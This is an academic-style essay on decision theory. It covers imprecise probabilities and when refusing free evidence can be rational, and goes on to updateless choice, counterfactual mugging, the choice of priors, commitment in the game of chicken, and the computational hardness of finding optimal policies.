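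Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, on which an act is ruled out only if another act is better according to every member. After learning which urn it was, the committee would be permitted either to bet or to refuse, and nobody knows in advance which it would do. For Mrs. Black, learning could be worth as much as 1.5, if the committee bets on urn X and refuses on urn Y, or as little as −0.5, if it does the reverse. Paying 0.1 to stay ignorant and then betting is worth 0.9, which is between those values, so neither option is certain to be better and both are permissible.

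They prove that this rule always permits accepting free evidence, though it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. They think no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better, and conclude that we should weaken the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. In their version, a rational agent may sometimes refuse free evidence but is never required to.

This answers the most serious objection to imprecise probabilities, but the permission to pay is still odd. Every member of the committee agrees that learning which urn it is and then betting regardless would be worth 1, more than the 0.9 from paying. Paying is permissible only because the members can't count on the committee to carry out this plan.

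The agent here has all the memory and computing power she needs, and she is certain how she will update. If an ideal agent can have imprecise probabilities, the problem arises for ideal agents too.

### Ignoring a patient's address

The committee has to decide whether to learn something, but Grünwald and Halpern (2004) consider someone who already has the information. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, they argue that she may do well to ignore it.

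In their example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and she knows the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but she doesn't know whether it is, or where. She knows the probability distribution of Y, the disease, but not how Y depends on X, the address.

Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have tuberculosis and the rest have flu, and that the doctor wants to be right as often as possible. If she ignores addresses and always diagnoses flu, she will be wrong 10% of the time, however tuberculosis is distributed across the city. If she instead considers every possible distribution and conditions each on the patient's address, her probability of tuberculosis dilates from 10% to the whole range from 0 to 1. The policy with the best worst case is then to toss a coin between the two diagnoses, and she will be wrong half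 the time.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring X is minimax optimal, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss. A policy that uses the address might do much better or much worse. If the doctor diagnosed tuberculosis in everyone from the east of the city and flu in everyone from the west, but all the tuberculosis patients lived in the west and all the flu patients in the east, she would be wrong every time. Always diagnosing flu also lets the doctor correctly estimate how often she will be wrong.

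The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the doctor knows nothing about how the disease depends on the address. If she knew the exact relationship, she should use it, and if she knew something about it, ignoring the address might or might not be minimax optimal. The other is that a mistake is equally bad whatever the address. Suppose X and Y can each be 0 or 1, she has to predict Y, and a mistake is twice as bad when X and Y differ. If the probability that Y is 1 lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the minimax policy uses X. She should predict the opposite of X with probability 2/3, because mistakes are worse when Y is the opposite of X.

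Minimax may not be the right standard, since it depends only on the worst case. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld also noticed that the best policy chosen in advance can differ from the safest act after the observation, and he saw this as a problem for minimax reasoning. Grünwald and Halpern reject minimax only when it is used to choose the safest act after each observation. They consider it reasonable either to ignore the information or to choose the minimax policy in advance, though they allow that other standards may sometimes be more appropriate.

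The doctor could also reach the same diagnosis by conditioning. Suppose she has a single prior that treats all the possible relationships between address and disease evenly. When she learns that the patient lives in the east, the possibilities with more tuberculosis there balance those with less, so the probability stays at 10%. She has used all her evidence, but the address has made no difference because she doesn't know whether it raises or lowers the probability of tuberculosis.

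### Learning too much from four patients

The two methods differ once the doctor has seen a few earlier patients. Grünwald and Halpern consider what they call pragmatic Bayesians, who adopt a "noninformative" prior, such as a uniform one, because it is convenient and usually works well. Such a prior, which Good's theorem would use to evaluate their method, may not express what they really think. It therefore makes more sense to evaluate the method by how it performs under different possible facts.

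Suppose a patient is equally likely to come from either of two neighbourhoods and equally likely to have either of two diseases, and the neighbourhood in fact makes no difference to the disease. Wrongly predicting the first disease gives a loss of 1.4, and wrongly predicting the second gives a loss of 1. Someone who ignores neighbourhoods always predicts the second disease, because the expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for always predicting the first.

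A doctor with a uniform prior has seen four earlier patients, and has a new one from neighbourhood k. She multiplies the even odds on the first disease by a correction based on her four cases:

(a + 1)/(b + 1) × (m + 2)/(n + 2)

Of the four patients, n had the first disease and m had the second, and a and b are the numbers of these, respectively, who came from neighbourhood k. If the result is above 1.4, she predicts the first disease. For example, if two patients had each disease, and both patients with the first came from k but only one with the second did, the odds are 3/2 × 4/4 = 1.5, so a coincidence leads her to make the worse prediction.

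Grünwald and Halpern report that she makes the worse prediction with a probability of about 0.35. Her expected loss is then 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07, or about 14%, higher than that of someone who ignores neighbourhoods. Counting all 256 equally likely samples gives smaller figures but the same conclusion. She makes the worse prediction in 72 of them, a probability of about 0.28, which raises her expected loss by about 11%.

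The result is about limited agents. A subjective Bayesian, whose prior expresses what she really believes, expects to gain from conditioning even on only four cases. The pragmatic doctor does badly because her uniform prior gives zero probability to the true hypothesis that the neighbourhood makes exactly no difference. She would do better if she started by giving that hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Even with the uniform prior, she learns that the neighbourhood makes no difference as she sees more patients.

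She can also gain much more than she loses. If the neighbourhood determined which disease a patient had, four cases would be enough for her to predict correctly every time, while someone who ignored neighbourhoods would be wrong half the time. She would gain 0.5, compared with the 0.07 she loses when neighbourhoods are irrelevant. Anyone who thinks a strong connection between neighbourhood and disease is at all likely should use the four cases.

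### Priors over infinitely many possibilities

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld collected exceptions to Good's theorem in a 2008 paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?* Some of their examples involve priors that break a standard law of probability. Neth quotes their conclusion that they know of only one theory on which nobody may pay to avoid free information, "Bayesian decision theory with a single countably-additive proper prior".

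"Single" rules out imprecise probabilities. A prior is countably additive if, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. It is proper if its total weight is 1. Statisticians sometimes use improper priors, such as one that gives equal weight to equal lengths of an infinite line, because they are convenient and often lead to sensible results once there are data.

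In a well-known kind of example, somebody picks two positive whole numbers, X and Y, and you think every number is equally likely for each. Then each number must have probability zero, since if each had a probability of even one in a million, the probabilities of the first two million numbers would add up to more than 1. But some number is certain to be picked, so your probabilities aren't countably additive.

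You can accept a bet that wins $3 if X is larger than Y and loses $1 otherwise. By symmetry, X is larger with probability 1/2, so the bet is worth $1. Now suppose you can first learn X. If X is 5,000, only 4,999 positive integers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so you become certain that Y is larger and refuse the bet. You would refuse it whatever X was. You know this in advance, so by your present probabilities learning X would cost you $1, and you should be willing to pay almost that much not to be told.

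Good's proof calculates the value of the bet by adding up the contributions from each possible observation. Here every observation has probability zero, so the contributions add up to zero instead of $1.

The problem disappears if there is a largest number. Suppose X and Y lie between 1 and 1,000,000. If X is 5,000, you should again be nearly certain that Y is larger, but X will be that small only one time in two hundred. You would do best to bet whenever X is above about 250,000, and learning X raises the expected value of your decision from $1 to about $1.13.

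These examples therefore concern only idealised agents with opinions about infinitely many possibilities. A real person guessing two numbers treats a number with a billion digits as less likely than 7. But some philosophers and statisticians deny that rationality requires countable additivity, so they have to accept that a person with no limitations can have reason to refuse free information.

### Hidden costs

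Defenders of Good's theorem often reply that the information in such cases wasn't really free. They are right about the crime novel, where the plot summary spoils the reader's suspense. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss a similar case.

Wheeler answers with a case of dilation in which any such disadvantage is hard to find. He isn't sure how likely Germany is to win the next football World Cup, and gives it a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone also tosses a fair coin. Let F be the claim that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. As with your friend's claim about the coin and p, the probability of F is exactly 1/2.

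He has to choose between a bet that wins €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false, and a certain loss of 50 cents. Without further information, the bet is worth nothing on average, so he prefers it to the loss. If he first learns how the coin landed, the probability of F spreads to between 0.1 and 0.9. At worst the bet is now worth −80 cents on average, so under gamma-maximin he chooses the certain loss, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Before the toss, he would therefore rather not hear the result.

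Hearing the result of a coin toss takes no time or money, spoils no pleasure and changes none of the payoffs. Wheeler's bettor is deciding alone, so his case also counts against Osborne's claim that such a person can always ignore what he has learned. He could ignore the result only by acting on a probability for F that he no longer has, which his rule for choosing forbids.

Bradley and Steele keep Good's definition, on which evidence is free if getting it leaves the available acts and their payoffs unchanged. Wheeler's coin toss meets this definition. One could object that the toss has a cost because it leads to a worse decision, but Bradley and Steele warn that counting this as a cost would make the principle trivial. If evidence counts as free only when one wouldn't pay to avoid it, then nobody ever pays to avoid free evidence, whatever theory they follow.

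A better response is to blame gamma-maximin, since he may still take the bet after the toss under Bradley and Steele's more permissive rule. Or one could blame imprecise probabilities themselves and treat the value of free information as a reason to have precise ones. Several economists and philosophers have argued this way against rivals to standard expected utility theory. Neth objects that the standard theory has no such advantage. It too requires Ann to refuse free information if she isn't certain that she will condition correctly, although her probabilities are precise and she always maximises expected utility.

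## Choosing a policy from the prior

Wheeler's bettor would rather not hear how the coin landed, because he foresees that he would then choose the certain loss of 50 cents. But he could also protect himself by choosing a policy in advance and sticking to it. Given his beliefs before the toss, taking the bet however the coin lands has an expected value of zero, and no other policy has as good a worst case. If he follows this policy, he can hear the result without harm.

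This is updateless choice, which means following the policy that was best by the prior, even after an observation makes another act look better. Despite the name, the bettor can still learn. He remembers the result and can work out how it bears on F, but he doesn't let it change which policy he follows.

### The procedure

An updateless chooser lists the policies open to her, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation. She scores each policy by its expected value under her prior and picks the best. When an observation arrives, she looks up the act that this policy assigns to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy f as

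EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum covers every possible outcome E. U(E) is how good E is, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The formula doesn't depend on what she has observed, so she can do the whole calculation in advance and then only has to remember the policy it selects.

In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry. The probability of rain is 20%, and the forecast is right 90% of the time, whether it rains or not. The probability that rain is forecast and it rains is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that rain is forecast but it stays dry is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Carrying the umbrella when the forecast is rain therefore adds 0.18 × 3 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.46 to a policy's value. Carrying it when the forecast is dry adds 0.02 × 3 − 0.72 × 1 = −0.66.

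| Policy | From days with a rain forecast | From days with a dry forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | 0.46 | −0.66 | −0.20 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry it if the forecast is rain | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Carry it if the forecast is dry | 0 | −0.66 | −0.66 |

The best policy is to follow the forecast, so an updateless chooser who hears that it will rain takes her umbrella. Someone who conditions on the forecast also takes hers, because the forecast raises her probability of rain to 9/13, or about 69%, which makes the umbrella worth about 1.8. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the two methods lead to identical policies in normal problems but may differ in some problems like Newcomb's.

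Now suppose she has a neighbour who can tell how she would act on any forecast. When the forecast is dry, he pays her 1 if she would have left the umbrella at home on a forecast of rain. The forecast is dry with probability 0.74, so never carrying the umbrella is now worth 0.74, more than the 0.46 from following the forecast. When the forecast is rain, she leaves the umbrella at home, although she is as sure of rain as anyone else. If a stranger then offers her an even bet on rain, she takes it, provided the neighbour doesn't care about bets. Her best policy uses the forecast for the bet but not for the umbrella.

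### Dai's case against updating

Wei Dai set out the idea in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and must return an output. Every copy of the algorithm that receives the same string returns the same output, including a copy inside a predictor's simulation. Dai therefore treats the universe as a large program that may run the algorithm in several places, and has the algorithm choose the output that gives the best outcome for the whole program.

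This algorithm never explicitly conditions on the forecast. After a forecast of rain, a Bayesian discards the possible worlds with a dry forecast and rescales the probabilities of the rest, while this algorithm keeps all the worlds in the sum. If nothing in the dry-forecast worlds depends on what the agent would do after a rain forecast, they add the same amount to the value of each act and don't affect the ranking. If the neighbour pays her in those worlds based on what she would do, they add more to one act than to the other, and discarding them can change the ranking. On this view, conditioning is a shortcut that works when the value of the discarded worlds doesn't depend on the choice.

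Dai uses an urn to show how the results of conditioning can appear without it. The urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw, the algorithm has to give a probability for red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. It looks for the rule with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Let q be the number that the rule assigns after a first red ball. It affects the score only in orders that start with red, and in four-ninths of those the second ball is red too. The best q is therefore the one that maximises

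(4/9) log q + (5/9) log(1 − q)

which is 4/9, the same probability that conditioning would give. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and the next answer is 3/8. Once all five red balls are out, the answer is 0.

The 2009 version of the algorithm picks the best output for the input it has received, which can fail when copies of it need to coordinate. Suppose two copies are in separate rooms, where one sees the number 1 and the other sees 2, and they win a prize if they press different buttons. The copy that sees 1 can't tell which button is better without knowing what the other will press. Dai later changed the algorithm to choose a whole policy, such as "left on 1, right on 2". Since the copies run the same code, they choose the same policy. McAllister's formula describes this later version.

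LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* adds an argument from stability. People who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, but would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. This gives them a reason to change how they make decisions, and an AI that rewrote its own code for that reason would be taking a risk. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for several versions of updateless choice about when agents keep their properties over time.

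Such results depend on assumptions, which may include that deciding now to bind oneself is correlated with the same things as deciding later. This could easily be false. For example, a programmer's decision about what a machine should do may be good evidence of what other programmers decide, while the machine's own decision a thousand years later may be better evidence about other machines.

### Whether she has beliefs about where she is

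Dai's algorithm finds all the places that receive its present input and chooses for all of them, without determining which of its copies it is. This raises the question of whether an updateless agent has any beliefs about where she is.

An agent who chooses a policy from her prior can have ordinary beliefs about the world. Her prior gives a probability to rain together with a rain forecast, and dividing this by the probability of a rain forecast gives a 69% chance of rain given the forecast. But if the same observation can occur twice in one world, the prior may not determine such a ratio. For example, Sleeping Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday if the coin lands tails, and a prior over heads and tails doesn't specify how to divide the probability of tails between the two days.

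As with Armstrong's coupons, the price she should pay for a bet depends on what she cares about, so her bets don't settle it either. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket worth £1 if it is Monday. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 2/3, a thirder's probability for Monday. If she cares about her average gain per waking, she should pay up to 3/4, Lewis's probability for Monday.

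One can conclude either that she has no belief about the day or that she has one but doesn't need it to choose. *Coherent Care*, an essay that defends much of updateless choice, runs into the same difficulty when it considers what it would take for an agent's beliefs about her own situation to match the facts. One natural definition requires a choice like the one between SSA and SIA, and the essay counts this requirement as a disadvantage.

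### Judging acts and judging procedures

CDT and EDT recommend an act based on an agent's present beliefs. *Coherent Care* treats them as competitors to updateless choice, although some people think they don't compete because finding the best act now and finding the best policy are different questions. The paper proposes judging a way of deciding as an engineer judges a design, by putting it into a problem and seeing how well it does on average. The problem should be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities the agent receives match what actually happens.

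By this test, paying in counterfactual mugging does better than refusing, though someone who refuses will again object to counting the tails branch. The best policy can still depend on what you see. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, suppose you see that the large box is empty before you decide whether to take the small one. *Coherent Care* has an updateless chooser leave the small box, since people who would do so find the large box full. A commenter objects that the predictor only considers what you would do if you saw the large box full. If so, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is full and take it when the large one is empty.

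Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, also scores whole theories, but from the position of a policy-maker who could get everyone in a population to follow the same one. Under Sjölander's "personal decision theory", each agent takes the act that would be best for that agent. Under CDT, as Sjölander defines it, each agent takes the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%. If everybody follows CDT and knows these figures, they all smoke, and 60% do well. Everybody would do well if they all followed personal decision theory and knew which group they belonged to.

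Sjölander proves that, under two assumptions, no theory scores higher than personal decision theory. Each agent must know exactly how much utility each act would bring her, and the theory she follows must affect her utility only through the act she takes. The first assumption is so strong that the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that people who can foresee the result of every act should take the best one.

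The second assumption is more relevant to updateless choice. It fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory someone follows, since the theory then affects what is in the opaque box. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects a follower of CDT to two-box, minus the same probability for a follower of EDT. If followers of EDT take one box, CDT scores higher only when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, Δ would have to be below 0.001, so EDT does better even if the predictor is only slightly sensitive to the theory.

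Sjölander's theorem helps show where choosing one act at a time can go wrong, though it isn't about updateless choice. Arbital makes a similar distinction. An agent who updates can expect to do well when her payoff depends only on what she does given the observations she actually has. An updateless agent can also do well when her payoff depends on what she would have done given other observations.

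### A prior that never catches up

How well an updateless choice turns out depends on the prior. Suppose the predictor asks an agent for $1 just after she learns that the coin landed heads. If the coin was fair, a policy of paying was worth $2. If it was weighted to land heads 90% of the time, the policy was worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.40. She is certain of heads in both cases, but by the prior she should pay if the coin was fair and refuse if it was weighted. *Coherent Care* calls this dependence on the prior a real drawback. Each calibrated problem has an updateless procedure that does best, but no single procedure does best in all of them, because somebody has to supply the prior. By contrast, EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs, and CDT needs only those beliefs and information about causes.

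An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary sense. If her prior allows for both fair and weighted coins, her policy can prescribe different acts after different evidence about the coin. But evidence doesn't reduce the weight she gives to other possible worlds whose outcomes depend on her choice. Suppose her prior gave a 1% probability to living on another planet, whose ruler pays 100 to anyone who would never carry an umbrella on Earth. Following the forecast on Earth is then worth 0.99 × 0.46, or about 0.46, and never carrying an umbrella is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. An agent who conditions would stop considering the ruler once she saw she was on Earth. The updateless agent never carries an umbrella, even though she also knows she is on Earth.

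Conditioning doesn't protect people from every strange hypothesis. Someone may believe that a god will reward her after death for getting wet, and nothing she sees on Earth will refute it. Defenders of updateless choice say that the remedy is the same whether or not an agent conditions, since a reasonable prior gives such beings very little weight, and beings with opposite tastes may cancel out. But an updateless agent also has to worry about possibilities she has ruled out, which an agent who conditions can ignore, and it would be a coincidence if they cancelled exactly.

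Repeating counterfactual mugging makes this cost more vivid. Suppose the predictor comes back every week about the same toss. She asks for another $1 each time if the coin landed heads, and would have paid $5 a week if it had landed tails. The hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first when judged by the prior. Some people who would pay once are reluctant to keep paying because of a coin toss whose result they have known for years. One reply is that a hundred payments of $1 are no different from a single payment of $100, so the repetition only raises the stakes.

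Higher stakes can matter by themselves. Say you have $500, and the predictor will visit five times. Each time you agree costs you $100 on heads and would have earned you $10,000 on tails. One suggestion is to treat the heads and tails versions of yourself as bargaining with each other and maximise the product of their final wealth. You should then agree twice, since 300 × 20,500 = 6.15 million is slightly more than the 6.1 million from agreeing three times. But this doesn't require departing from the prior, because maximising the product is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of your wealth with heads and tails equally likely. An updateless chooser who stakes her money as Abramowitz recommends would therefore also agree twice.

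### Learning what the problem is

In a puzzle, we are given a prior on which the coin is fair and the predictor reliable. A real person has to learn these things, perhaps from the predictor's record with other people, and the prior she had before she learned them may favor a different policy. She should pay if she uses her prior from just before the toss, but refuse if she uses one from a time when she thought she was as likely to meet someone who rewards refusal as to meet the predictor. The usual case for paying therefore assumes that she has conditioned on everything in the puzzle except how the coin landed, and the procedure gives no reason to stop conditioning at that point.

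She needs a broad prior to learn which problem she faces, but a broad prior also includes the ruler of the other planet. She could exclude worlds that depend so heavily on what she does elsewhere, but she would then need a reason to think the real world isn't like that.

### A digit of pi

It is even harder to say how far back the agent should go when the fact is mathematical. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If it is even, the predictor pays her $5, provided she would have paid had it been odd. Before she calculates the digit, odd and even look equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $2. But if the digit is odd, it couldn't have been even, and there is no possible world in which she receives the $5.

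Whether you should calculate the digit and refuse if it is odd depends on how the predictor reasons about an impossible situation. The argument for this policy is that it seems to win either way. If the digit is odd, you keep your dollar. If it is even, a simulation of you that hears "odd" will do the calculation, find that the digit is even, and pay, so you get the $5. The argument against it is that this is the wrong simulation, because the predictor wants to know what you would do if the digit were odd and your calculation showed that it was odd. In that case you would refuse. Dai's post assumes that the algorithm has a "mathematical intuition" for questions about such situations, and lists reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

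If your prior included all of mathematics, you would never pay when the digit is odd, but you need some mathematics in it to add up the payoffs. *Coherent Care* counts the choice of a prior, including which mathematical truths to put in it, among the main philosophical questions for defenders of updateless choice.

A simple compromise is to update on what you calculate but not on what you observe. You would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and you would still pay when the predictor uses a coin. But calculation and observation are hard to separate, since reading the digit off a calculator's screen is observing the result of a calculation.

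You may also need the digit for something else, such as a question on a quiz show. Your policy can be to give the quizmaster the calculated answer and still pay the predictor. This works if you can foresee where the digit will matter, but people usually can't foresee every use of a fact.

### When acts should depend on information

Some researchers who have studied updateless choice argue that any rule for deciding which facts to act on must depend on what the agent already believes. Their main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 3.

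A driver can watch the other and swerve if he goes straight, or she can commit to going straight whatever he does. Let q be the probability that he is watching and would swerve if she committed. Otherwise, assume he has already committed to going straight. If both watch, both swerve. Committing is worth 3q − 10(1 − q) to her, and watching is worth 2q + (1 − q), so she should commit if q is above 11/12. If both drivers start out 95% sure that the other will give way, both commit and crash.

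One driver might want to learn more about the other before she commits. But if he can predict that her act will depend on what she learns, he gains by committing first. She might instead learn everything before deciding which facts to use. He can still exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she has chosen her policy from the prior. So how much her act should depend on information depends on her prior beliefs, and two drivers with different prior beliefs may make commitments that clash.

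Defenders of updateless choice deny that such an agent would be afraid to learn. She can learn everything about the other driver and still do what she would have wanted in advance, so she has no reason to stay ignorant unless someone punishes her just for knowing. The critics accept this, but their argument is about whether her act should depend on the information, and it applies even if she always learns it.

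A further reply is that she doesn't have to give way every time the other driver has committed. If she goes straight against him with probability r, he gets 3(1 − r) − 10r = 3 − 13r. If r is above 1/13, this is less than the 2 he would have got if both had swerved, so a driver who can predict her policy would do better not to commit. But some drivers will have committed without thinking about her at all. Against them, she gets 1 − 11r instead of 1 and deters nobody. Whether the threat is worthwhile therefore still depends on what she believes about other drivers.

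Others think the problem lies in games with several players, and that no theory of individual choice will remove it. Much of the debate is about whether very capable AI systems would avoid such clashes. Optimists expect them to be clever enough to coordinate, but pessimists answer that they would also be better at exploiting one another.

### Open-minded updateless choice

In open-minded updateless choice, an agent revises her prior when she becomes aware of a possibility she had never considered, or when she changes her mind about how one should set a prior. She then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. She does not revise her prior in response to ordinary evidence, such as the result of a coin toss.

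Suppose the driver committed to going straight because she had never considered that anyone else might do the same. Under ordinary updateless choice, she keeps to her policy even after this possibility occurs to her. Under the open-minded version, she adds such drivers to her prior, and if this lowers q below 11/12, she watches the other driver instead.

But if other people know she will revise her policy, they may gain by drawing her attention to possibilities that would lead her to revise it in their favor. Defenders answer that she can take this danger into account if she knows of it, and that it would be arbitrary to assume it if she doesn't. Critics think the proposal only helps her choose the commitments that look safest given what she now knows, so her choice still depends on her prior. She also has to distinguish becoming aware of a possibility from learning that it is likely, which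 may be difficult in practice.

A related idea is to let the prior lag behind the agent's beliefs, for example by having her always use the beliefs she had a year ago. She would then pay the predictor for last week's toss, but if the predictor kept coming back about the same toss, she would stop after a year. She would also stop going without an umbrella for the sake of the ruler on the other planet. But before the toss, she would have wanted to bind herself to go on paying, so her plan and her later choice still conflict, but a year later.

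### Finding the best policy

Listing every policy is easy when there are only two forecasts. With two acts and twenty possible observations, there are 2²⁰ policies, or more than a million. If the payoffs separate, she can choose the best act for each observation on its own, without comparing every policy. If they don't, finding the best policy can be extremely hard.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, study agents who forget things they used to know. In one of their examples, a player comes to as many as three junctions that she can't tell apart, and at each she can continue or exit. She gets 10 if she continues twice and then exits, 1 if she continues three times, and nothing otherwise. If she continues with probability p each time, her policy is worth

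10p²(1 − p) + p³

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The best policy, continuing with probability 20/27, is worth about 1.83.

The value of a policy is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, so finding the best policy means finding the polynomial's highest point. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result from papers of 1992 and 2023 that it is NP-complete even to decide whether some policy reaches a given value or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin of less than 1/8. Roughly, this means that one can quickly check a proposed policy, but nobody knows a method that solves the problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Settling for a nearly optimal policy therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

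The result is about forgetful agents, but predictors can cause a similar problem for agents with perfect memory, because predictors can also stop the payoffs from separating.

Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for CDT equilibria, policies that a player can't improve by changing one choice on one occasion. They tried several methods on 61 problems, some of them based on testing AI agents in simulations. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching methods found equilibria much faster than standard methods, often by orders of magnitude, and the resulting policies were at least as good. But an equilibrium can be far from the best policy. In Psy-Kosh's problem, for example, the policy of always saying yea is an equilibrium but is far from the best.
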